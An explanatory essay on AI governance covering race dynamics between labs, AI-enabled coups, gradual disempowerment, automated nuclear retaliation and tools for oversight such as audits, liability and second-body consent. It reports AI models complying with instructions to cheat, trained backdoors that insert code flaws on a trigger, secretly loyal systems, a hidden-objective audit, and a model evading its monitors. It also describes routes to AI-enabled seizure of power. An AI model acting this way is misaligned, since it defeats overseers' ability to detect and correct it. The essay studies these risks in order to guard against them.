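Some people who build AI want to slow its development. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that increasingly independent AI systems could escape human control. Amodei then called on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. He wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among the leading developers, and international cooperation. Social Europe reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, also called for stronger safeguards.

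President Trump rejected new guardrails, arguing that they would benefit China, and at the end of September settled for a voluntary accord with the companies. Chinese officials objected to Amodei's plan as an American attempt to contain China. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, cautioned against fear-based messages and said that countries could fall behind if they did not take advantage of AI.

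Leaders of the same company can also disagree. Brockman had already given $25 million to Leading the Future when Altman was calling for safeguards. He dropped a plan to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Those employees had no formal say over his money, but the company depends on their work. This gave them some of the power to withhold cooperation that Scarry thinks soldiers lost to nuclear weapons.

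The leaders who ask for rules may have selfish reasons. NDTV Profit mentions the criticism that regulation backed by OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. That is a good reason to read the companies' proposals closely, though an executive can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from rules on it.

### A race that nobody wants?

Amodei and Altman could both want slower development and still keep building as fast as they can. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are only illustrative and rate how good each result is for the first company.

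| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The first company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| The first company races | 4 | 2 |

The first company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2, when they could both have had 3. Neither company can escape this by being more responsible on its own, but a rule that binds both would make both better off.

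OpenAI's rules show some of this pressure. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. But the table is too simple to explain everything OpenAI did in 2026. OpenAI paused training and withheld a finished model without waiting for anyone else to do the same, which suggests that a short delay does less harm to a company than companies sometimes claim, or that another accident would have harmed OpenAI more than the delay did.

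One way to tell people who race reluctantly from those who want to race is to offer a limit that binds everybody. Amodei asked for something close to that. The backers of Leading the Future spent millions to keep regulation light, so at least some of them seem to prefer the race. Trump is harder to classify. He says he worries that the United States would slow down alone, and no agreement with China that inspectors could verify was available to him. But he also rejected domestic guardrails that might have slowed American companies very little.

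Large majorities want binding independent standards, but by the election Congress and the president had not provided them. Some of the most powerful people in the industry were asking for much the same thing as the public, and they were losing to other members of the elite. "Elites against the people" therefore describes the result better than it describes the two sides. A national vote on independent standards would very probably have passed, so the counterfactual test gives a fairly clear answer on binding rules.

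It is much less certain that citizens would have stopped Astra. Only 30% wanted development to stop until somebody could evaluate safety, and a model with its most dangerous functions locked might have satisfied many of the 47% who wanted to slow down. A vote would more likely have changed who checked the model and how long the checks took. American voters also have no power over Chinese companies. Those who wanted both a slower pace and a lead over China would have had to decide which mattered more, which might have been harder than telling a pollster that safety comes first.

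## How AI could let a few people act without many helpers

OpenAI's employees had some influence over Brockman's political donations because the company needed their work. Rulers also depend on other people's work. A president who wants to lock up the opposition needs police to make the arrests, officials to draw up lists, engineers to keep communications running and taxpayers to fund the operation. Any of them can refuse. This check on rulers existed before elections and can work where there are none, but advanced AI could weaken it by doing the helpers' jobs.

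### The power to refuse

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed an official named Wolfgang Kapp as head of the German government. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off much of the city's transport, water and power. Kapp gave up after four days.

Suppose a plan needs k people, all of them essential, and each has an independent probability r of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is

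(1 − r)^k.

If a plan needs 20 helpers (k = 20) and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing (r = 0.1), the chance that all of them help is 12%. If machines that never refuse replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 59%.

Rulers usually limit the effect of refusals by picking loyal helpers and replacing the ones who refuse. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and other commanders carried out the order.

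AI systems might also refuse orders if their makers trained them to, but copies of one system would tend to make the same choice. If a system has a 10% chance of refusing an order and its 20 copies always make the same choice, the chance that all of them comply is 90%, compared with 12% for 20 people who each have a 10% chance of refusing and decide independently.

The power to refuse orders does not always protect the public. In 1920 army commanders would not fire on Kapp's troops, even though those troops were overthrowing an elected government. People also rarely refuse to do harm they approve of. In the 2024 survey, about half of Americans with military training said they would obey a nuclear launch order.

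### Did mass armies bring democracy?

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an online forum, sets out a common argument that ordinary people gained political power because rulers needed them as soldiers. Armoured horsemen were expensive and took years to train, which suited aristocracies. Guns made large armies of ordinary men more effective, and rulers had to give those men a reason to fight. Some dates fit this argument. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after two years of conscription, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men for Vietnam.

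Other dates fit the essay's argument badly. One reader replied that archers, pikemen and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, centuries before most of Europe became democratic. Another thought the important factor was a large class of skilled and fairly prosperous fighters, such as the heavy infantry of Athens, rather than masses of untrained peasants.

Conscript dictatorships are a bigger problem for the argument. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union drafted millions of men, and North Korea still has one of the world's largest conscript armies. Prussia introduced lasting conscription in 1814 but did not make its government answerable to parliament for another century. A ruler who needs soldiers can secure their obedience with pay, nationalism or fear as well as with votes. Mutinous soldiers in Petrograd helped bring down the tsar in 1917, but little more than a year later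 the Bolshevik dictatorship was conscripting its own army.

Mass armies therefore probably gave ordinary people bargaining power but did not determine what they got for it. Democracy can survive the loss of such armies. Britain and the United States ended conscription decades ago and still hold elections, though they still need volunteers to fight and workers to pay taxes. One worry in the essay is that robot soldiers and automated industry could remove those needs too.

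### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. The group might be a head of government, some military officers or the leaders of an AI company. The paper identifies three dangers, which could occur together.

One possibility is that leaders replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. For this to work, the systems would have to do the jobs of officials, analysts and eventually soldiers well enough to replace them. They would also have to obey orders that those people would have resisted.

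Evidence for the second condition is stronger than for the first. In an experiment that Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people could earn more money by having someone else, or a language model, misreport the results of die rolls. When told to cheat outright, the models usually complied, while most of the human helpers did not. Misreporting die rolls is much less serious than helping with a coup, and developers can train models to refuse. OpenAI's Astra, for example, refused most forbidden hacking requests in tests. But a leader who controlled a model's training could make different choices from OpenAI's about what it should refuse.

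No government is known to have an AI workforce that could control a country by itself. Armed drones have changed the war in Ukraine, but it still takes many people to build, supply and operate them. Replacing staff with AI would be much less dangerous if the law required people to hold the posts that control force, and if military AI systems refused plainly illegal orders no matter who gave them.

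Another danger is a hidden loyalty, where someone secretly trains a system to serve one person or group while it appears to serve its users. Whoever did this would need access to the training process, the loyalty would have to survive testing, and the system would have to be used somewhere important, such as a defence ministry. If the system helped to build its successors, it might also pass the loyalty on.

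Researchers have shown that parts of this are possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, also at Anthropic, four teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

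An insider has also changed a real chatbot. In May 2025 Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was crude. Most political shaping of AI is more open. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) mentions that Musk has advertised Grok as "anti-woke" and that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions. These examples don't show that anyone has put a secretly loyal system into a government. The Anthropic exercise suggests that inspection could catch such a system, but only if the inspectors can see more than an ordinary user can.

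A few people might also get exclusive access to the strongest models. To act without many helpers, they would need a system far better at tasks such as planning, hacking or designing weapons than anything their opponents had, and enough computers to run many copies of it. Other people would have to be unaware of the system or unable to stop them from using it.

Access to some AI has already been restricted, as with Astra's hacking functions and Anthropic's models. But exclusive access gives a decisive advantage only if competitors are far behind. Several companies in the United States and China build advanced models, and some, such as DeepSeek, let anyone download theirs.

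Wider access to a dangerous model would reduce the risk of a coup, but more people could then misuse the model on their own. A compromise is to share access only among bodies that would not easily conspire, such as a legislature, a court, rival companies and independent testers.

### Objections to the coup argument

Measures to protect against coups could also help leaders gain power. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader suggested that leaders might use the danger as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies. The reader, who did not fully endorse this cynical view, added that leaders who feared a coup might also speed up the race with China. The first concern is a good argument against letting a president appoint all the supervisors, but it does not reduce the danger of a coup.

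Another argument in the discussion is that preventing coups would be worth the effort even if a takeover by people were only a tenth as bad as one by AI systems acting for themselves, because the problem is neglected. One respondent doubted that this follows. Another respondent to *AI-enabled coups* argues that the two dangers are connected. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it with a great deal, and they can't have many others oversee it, because the plot depends on keeping them out. If the system had aims of its own, it would have an unusually good opportunity to act on them.

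Whoever seizes power in a coup also has to keep it. Some readers of the rifleman essay argued that robots could not protect mines and factories from a hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the people living there. If they are right, rulers will still need some public consent. But their argument assumes either that the economy needs the population or that the ruler will not resort to mass killing. AI could end the economy's need for the population, and history gives little reason to expect that rulers will refrain from mass killing.

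Surveillance might help a ruler stop resistance before it spreads, but it would make mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026) argues that any system for predicting threats forces an autocrat to choose between false alarms, which cause a backlash, and missed threats. Suppose that 5,000 of a country's 50 million adults are plotting against the ruler. A system that detects 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 4,500 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. A stricter system that wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000 but detects half the plotters would flag about 5,000 innocent people and miss 2,500 plotters.

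The article uses China as its example of a government that alternates between tightening and loosening control. The dilemma would be less of a problem for a ruler who could replace those 500,000 people than it is for one who needs them to keep working.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose influence without anyone seizing power. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments use it because it makes faster or better decisions. Each step may look reasonable, and elections may continue. But institutions serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As that need disappears, votes and consumer choices carry less weight, and institutions have less reason to serve the people who depend on them.

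A government could depend less on its citizens if AI companies paid most of its taxes. Suppose it gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on workers and 10% from AI companies. If a protest stops a fifth of the workers' tax payments, the government loses 18% of its revenue. If the companies instead provide 90%, the same protest costs it 2%, and it has more reason to worry about offending the companies.

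Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, reported no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Strong institutions may therefore survive when taxpayers lose bargaining power. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work, and a highly automated state might not need its citizens' labor.

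In the model of the reckless ruler, which draws on selectorate theory, the danger comes from a leader who needs the support of only a few people. Gradual disempowerment could put a leader in that position without any change in the constitution. It separates elites from citizens less clearly than a coup does, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people in general to lose influence, which could eventually include the executives and ministers who approved each step.

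### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks this account leaves out politics. He argues that it includes feedback that worsens the decline but hardly any that would slow it, and that it treats people as onlookers. People have often fought technologies that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI. Jedlička also thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely because he expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's labour and welfare protections perhaps softening the shock.

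He is probably right about the early stages, as the American campaigns against data centres suggest. But his examples also show why resistance might fail later. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the soldiers obeyed. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed writers. If AI could do the work, a strike would do an employer little harm. People can therefore resist more effectively if they act while others still need them.

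*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects, more optimistically, that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help, whereas in a coup it may be too late once the danger is obvious. But time helps only if the people who notice the problem can act on it. TEPCO had years of warnings about tsunamis, and the people living near its plant, who would have gained most from a response, did not see them.

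The same essay argues that human leaders are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-designed AI could be a serious mistake. This is Dahl's problem of guardianship, with machines as the guardians. Citizens would benefit from better decisions, but they would still need a way to check that the system served them and to take back its authority if it did not.

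Citizens might also keep an income after losing their jobs, if they owned shares in AI companies or if governments taxed the companies and distributed the money. That would prevent poverty while the arrangement lasted, but it would not by itself restore citizens' power to refuse to cooperate, because somebody would have to enforce the shareholders' rights and the tax laws against the people who controlled the machines.

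### Handing the nuclear decision to a machine

Nuclear strategy gives leaders another reason to remove people who might refuse orders. It is hard to convincingly threaten a country that can strike back, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. Suppose an enemy thinks there is a 50% chance that a president would order a strike and a 60% chance that officers would then carry it out, which gives a 30% chance of being hit. Removing the officers from the process raises that to 50%. A machine that launches without the president's approval could strengthen the threat further, bringing the chance close to 100%, because the president could no longer reconsider.

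Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea with two samples of British citizens and 117 members of parliament. They registered their predictions in advance. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Everyone read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. The citizens read one version, and the members of parliament read both.

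The table compares the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin.

| Question | First sample of citizens (800) | Members of parliament (117) |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line? | About 12 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| How likely is Russia to launch by mistake? | About 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
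| Should Britain cross the line with its allies? | Strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Support about 9 points lower |

Automation made the threat more believable to citizens but not to the politicians. The politicians were still less willing to defy an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could reason with the machine, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

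The evidence that automating the threat affects willingness to act is not very strong. In the first experiment, citizens read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that wording for about 1,060 other citizens, the automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. Among the 117 politicians, the nine-point effect amounts to about ten people. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In all three samples, people found an explicit threat more believable than a vague one and were less willing to defy it.

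In the story, British and American intelligence agencies also confirm that the system is switched on, but a real enemy might suspect a bluff or a hidden override. To get the advantage, a leader would have to advertise that nobody could stop the launch. A false alarm could then trigger it, with no officer like Petrov to question the warning. Schwartz and Horowitz, who do not recommend such systems, warn that leaders may be tempted by them.

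During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. It used sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker, who could still have refused. The Soviet government seems to have wanted to be sure of retaliating even if its leaders were killed. That assurance may have made the leaders less hasty in responding to a warning. The government evidently did not build the system to frighten enemies, since it kept it secret.

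According to Schwartz and Horowitz, China, France, Britain and the United States have committed to limiting AI and automation in nuclear command. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which inherited Dead Hand, is not among the four countries.

A promise that a person will make the final decision still allows AI to be used in earlier steps, such as detecting an attack or choosing targets. A president with a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would formally be in control, but people tend to trust computers too much, especially when short of time. Such promises are also hard to verify, because the difference between a system that waits for a person's approval and one that does not may be a few lines of software.

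## Designing oversight and accountability for advanced AI

A promise to keep a person in charge of a nuclear launch is worth little if nobody outside the government can check it or punish a breach. Promises about AI have the same weakness. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses Mark Bovens's division of accountability into transparency (outsiders can see what an institution is doing), answerability (they can make it explain itself) and sanctions (they can penalise it). By December 2026 AI companies were publishing a good deal about their models. But outside the European Union, hardly anyone could have penalised them, before any harm occurred, for releasing a dangerous model.

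### Promises

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is what one would expect in a race between two companies, because a pledge that binds only one of them hurts it most when the other is close behind. Anthropic made the change openly, and a candid policy may be better than a pledge that nobody means to keep. But no one outside the company had to agree to the change. Self-imposed limits can hold, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company can drop them whenever it wants.

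On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that put some of these promises into a public document. According to the text in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company will monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board will oversee everyone involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

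The accord initially set no deadlines. A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same January date.

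The accord might still be enforceable. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. Cato favours light regulation and likes the accord's flexibility, but complains that nobody has defined "robust" controls or specified the penalties. This approach would not cover companies that never signed. The FTC would also be punishing companies for misleading the public, not for endangering it, so a company that openly promised little would be fairly safe.

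Six weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed a similar document in Paris. Unlike the accord, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) includes a promise that developers will be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The declaration contains no penalties. Britain, France, Japan and Canada signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not.

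### What the law can compel

The European Union's AI Act is the main exception to this reliance on promises. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which place extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones. California and New York have passed narrower laws, which mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

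| Rule | Who can compel whom | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Companies do not need approval before release |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that hides an incident or ignores its own safety plan | The developer writes the plan |
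| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours | Companies do not need approval before release |
| American export controls | The Commerce Department can order a company to cut off foreign users, as it did with Anthropic | Officials need not explain themselves publicly |
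| White House accord | Possibly the FTC, against a company that breaks its word | Voluntary |
| Paris Declaration | Nobody | Voluntary |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million for one violation in California. The embarrassment of a lawsuit in California would probably worry the company more than the fine.

The federal government has tried to stop states from going further. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports privacy lawyer Alan Butler's objection that a president has no authority to abolish state laws. Political pressure may still block state legislation. In Utah, Republican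 legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would require public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, and give whistleblowers a right to sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", and Fiefia plans to try again.

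Companies reasonably complain that differing state laws can be expensive, especially for small firms. The industry's estimate of what overriding those laws would save is much less convincing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the estimate as about $600 billion for the federal government by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the trade group expects from faster adoption of AI, on its own assumptions. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Butler's answer to the complaint is for Congress to pass a national law that matches the strongest state protections.

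Congress may move in that direction. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from a Republican and a Democrat, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, the Democrat, now wants stricter state laws to survive. Her new version would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors, but her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and many more to override a veto.

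### Auditors and evaluators

OpenAI judged Astra by its own tests and standard. An independent audit is meant to let someone outside the company examine the evidence and help decide the conclusion. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how such an audit could go wrong. The auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking. It might agree to a narrow scope, so that customers mistake a report on a few safeguards for approval of the whole system. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the company may press it to soften the wording. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from strict rules about who may perform them, but her examples are plausible. Cato, by contrast, sees the companies' freedom to choose an auditor as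 an advantage, because it avoids government licensing.

The best evidence on that disagreement comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo and three colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Judging an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke, but auditors paid by developers would face the same temptation to please their client. A fee on developers could fund auditors chosen by someone else. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, took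 a milder approach, proposing a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct.

Even an honest auditor can fail for lack of access, as Japan's new nuclear regulator did when Chubu Electric supplied false data. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would help, because the evaluators could read training records and talk to staff. In an Anthropic exercise, only teams that could examine a model's internals and training data found its hidden objective. But evaluators who spend years among the people they are checking may come to share their views. American bank supervisors, who have long worked inside the largest banks, rotate their examiners partly for that reason. Giving more people access to a valuable model also raises the risk that someone will leak it.

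### A regulator with one job

A government regulator can refuse permission, which an auditor usually cannot. Japan showed the danger of putting nuclear regulators in the same ministry as the officials who promote the industry. The United States has a similar arrangement for AI. The Commerce Department promotes American technology exports, but it also decides which chips may go abroad, houses the government's AI testing centre and issued the June order against Anthropic.

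A recent case shows why this is a concern. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that the agents' investigation continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the sequence alone doesn't prove favouritism, but an agency with no interest in Nvidia's sales would face less suspicion.

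A separate regulator might still depend on the industry for expertise, because AI companies can pay the engineers it needs far more than it can. It could also become too cautious, because the public blames regulators for accidents they allowed but seldom for delaying medicines or cheap electricity. Germany's reactor closures suggest that the losses from such caution can be large. Licensing only the few most powerful models would reduce those losses, and a right of appeal to a court would guard against officials using licences to punish a company they dislike.

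### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Disclosure addresses the failure at Fukushima, where people living beside the plant never saw the estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. It is the cheapest tool and the one legislators try first. It works only if someone who reads the disclosed information can act on it, and a company can often satisfy the law with vague language. Some facts should also stay private for a while, because a full description of how a model breaks into a power grid would help attackers as well as voters.

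Whistleblowers matter because a company chooses what goes into its reports. At Chubu, the regulator learned of the fraud only when someone went outside the company. An employee of an AI company who does the same risks their career and perhaps a large amount of money in shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

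The governments that signed in Paris promised confidential channels for people who report systemic risks on reasonable grounds. California's law already protects some safety staff at large developers. Fiefia's right to sue would be stronger, since the employee would not have to wait for an official to take up the case. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them takes time, but this burden seems small compared with the harm one accurate complaint could prevent.

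### Liability

Liability is meant to correct the unequal stakes that make some rulers reckless. A company that must pay its victims bears more of the loss, which raises c in the model of the ruler's gamble. Nobody has to predict the danger or write a detailed rule, and the company that knows most about the risk has a reason to reduce it.

Nuclear power gives reasons to doubt that liability will make AI developers careful enough. Japanese law made reactor operators liable for accident damage without limit, even if they were not at fault, and TEPCO still postponed its tsunami defences. The damage from the Fukushima accident was far more than the company could pay, and the government had to support it. The owners of any company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose releasing an AI model brings a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm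 is $10 billion, but the owners expect to lose only $1 billion.

Compulsory insurance can reduce that gap, because an insurer has reason to inspect the company and to charge more for a careless release. American reactor owners must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after an accident, although Congress capped what they owe. With AI, it may be hard to prove which model helped a hacker, or that the hacker would have failed without it. Victims abroad would face a further obstacle, because responsibility for harm that crosses borders is unclear. The Paris signatories recognised the need to clarify it but did not say how.

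Some proposals would limit AI developers' liability in exchange for oversight. SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models and that certified developers get some protection in court. This would encourage companies to submit to inspection, but it could also encourage them to seek the most lenient certifier and leave victims with less legal recourse if the certifier was wrong.

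### Consent from a second body

None of these tools prevents one determined chief executive from releasing a model if the law allows it, but requiring a second body to agree would. The case for sole authority over nuclear weapons is that decisions may have to be made quickly. That argument does not apply here, since OpenAI took 27 days to release Astra after its first warning.

Which second body is chosen matters more than whether there is one. Britain had a veto over the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 but consented with little discussion. A company's board has good access to the facts but may be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, then took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Employees' power to refuse can check management, but in this case it defeated the board that was meant to supervise management. The board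 committees in the accord will oversee controls and repairs, but the published text does not give them a veto over releases.

Several checks may also miss the same dangers. If a company, an auditor and a regulator each independently miss 20% of serious dangers, all three would miss the same danger only 0.8% of the time. If the auditor and regulator rely only on the company's tests, all three could miss it 20% of the time. Rost fears that with systems far more capable than people, checks that once worked independently would fail together, because each depends on people understanding what they oversee. Such systems do not yet exist, but Astra could already sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

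A legislature is the most democratic choice for the second body, but it is the least practical for decisions on individual releases. Congress could hardly debate every new model, and its members would depend on the same experts. It could more sensibly vote on how dangerous a model must be before its release needs permission, and let a regulator refuse that permission. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. If the president controlled the regulator, however, the law would give one person more power. Fixed terms for the regulator's members, and a requirement to report refusals and approvals to both parties in Congress, would reduce that danger.

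### Citizens as rule-writers

Dahl argued that technical knowledge does not settle how much risk a society should accept. AI companies currently make that judgement for everyone. Citizen panels address this problem by giving the public a say in the judgement, which better experts alone would not do.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, tested whether the public could write the principles that guide a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers combined the popular ones into a "constitution" and trained a small model on it. About half the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution, but the public put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution did about as well on language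 and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

The experiment makes it hard to claim that ordinary people would write foolish or unworkable rules, but we can learn much less from it about who would control a dangerous model. The participants decided how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should release it, and the company was free to ignore them. They also voted quickly and online, without the months of questioning that helped the Cambridge review board. A panel like Cambridge's would be too slow for a single release, but it could recommend thresholds for a legislature to adopt. Its cost is modest, and it is more likely to fail because a company or ministry picks a harmless question, publishes the answer and carries on as before.

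### Keeping access narrow without giving a few people control

Keeping a dangerous system away from the public reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but it gives an advantage to whoever still has it. As in the earlier formula for lone attackers, N people can each misuse the system alone, with a yearly chance of q. Let h be the harm of one attack, s the yearly chance that those who control the strongest version use it to seize power, and H the harm if they succeed. When the risks are small, the expected yearly harm is roughly

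Nqh + sH.

Restricting access lowers N, the number of people who can use the system, but may raise s, the annual chance of a seizure of power. Suppose 10,000 people lose access, each of whom had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using the system for an attack. That prevents 0.01 attacks a year on average. If the restriction also raises s from 0.1% to 0.5%, it reduces expected harm only if a seizure of power is less than 2.5 times as bad as an attack. Most people would think a lasting dictatorship was more than 2.5 times as bad.

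Now suppose that a second body must approve any use of the system, and that it would go along with a plot a quarter of the time. Then s rises only to 0.125%, and the restriction is worth having unless a seizure of power is more than 40 times as bad as an attack. Nobody knows the real values, and the formula leaves out the benefits of wide access, including its use in defence. But the formula suggests that narrow access is much safer when more than one body controls it.

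| Arrangement | Misuse by many users | Misuse by those in control |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Highest, because anyone can download the model | Lowest, although people with the most computers still gain most |
| Licensed access | Lower, if the checks on users work | Depends on who grants licences and who can overrule them |
| Single state project | Low, unless someone steals the model | Highest, especially if one leader directs it |
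| Shared international control | Low, if no member leaks the model | Lower, if members can block one another |

Open release is hard to undo. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it on dangerous material, and that little can stop the model from spreading afterwards. This hardly matters for models that add little to what attackers can already do, and open release keeps power dispersed. Open release is much harder to defend for a model with Astra's hacking ability.

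A single state project would put a technology useful for surveillance, propaganda and war under one government. Sole authority over nuclear weapons offers little reassurance as a precedent. Rivals might also try to stop the project before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, against any country that seeks AI dominance. They think this could deter such attempts, much as the fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Such threats could also start a war if one side misjudged what the other was building.

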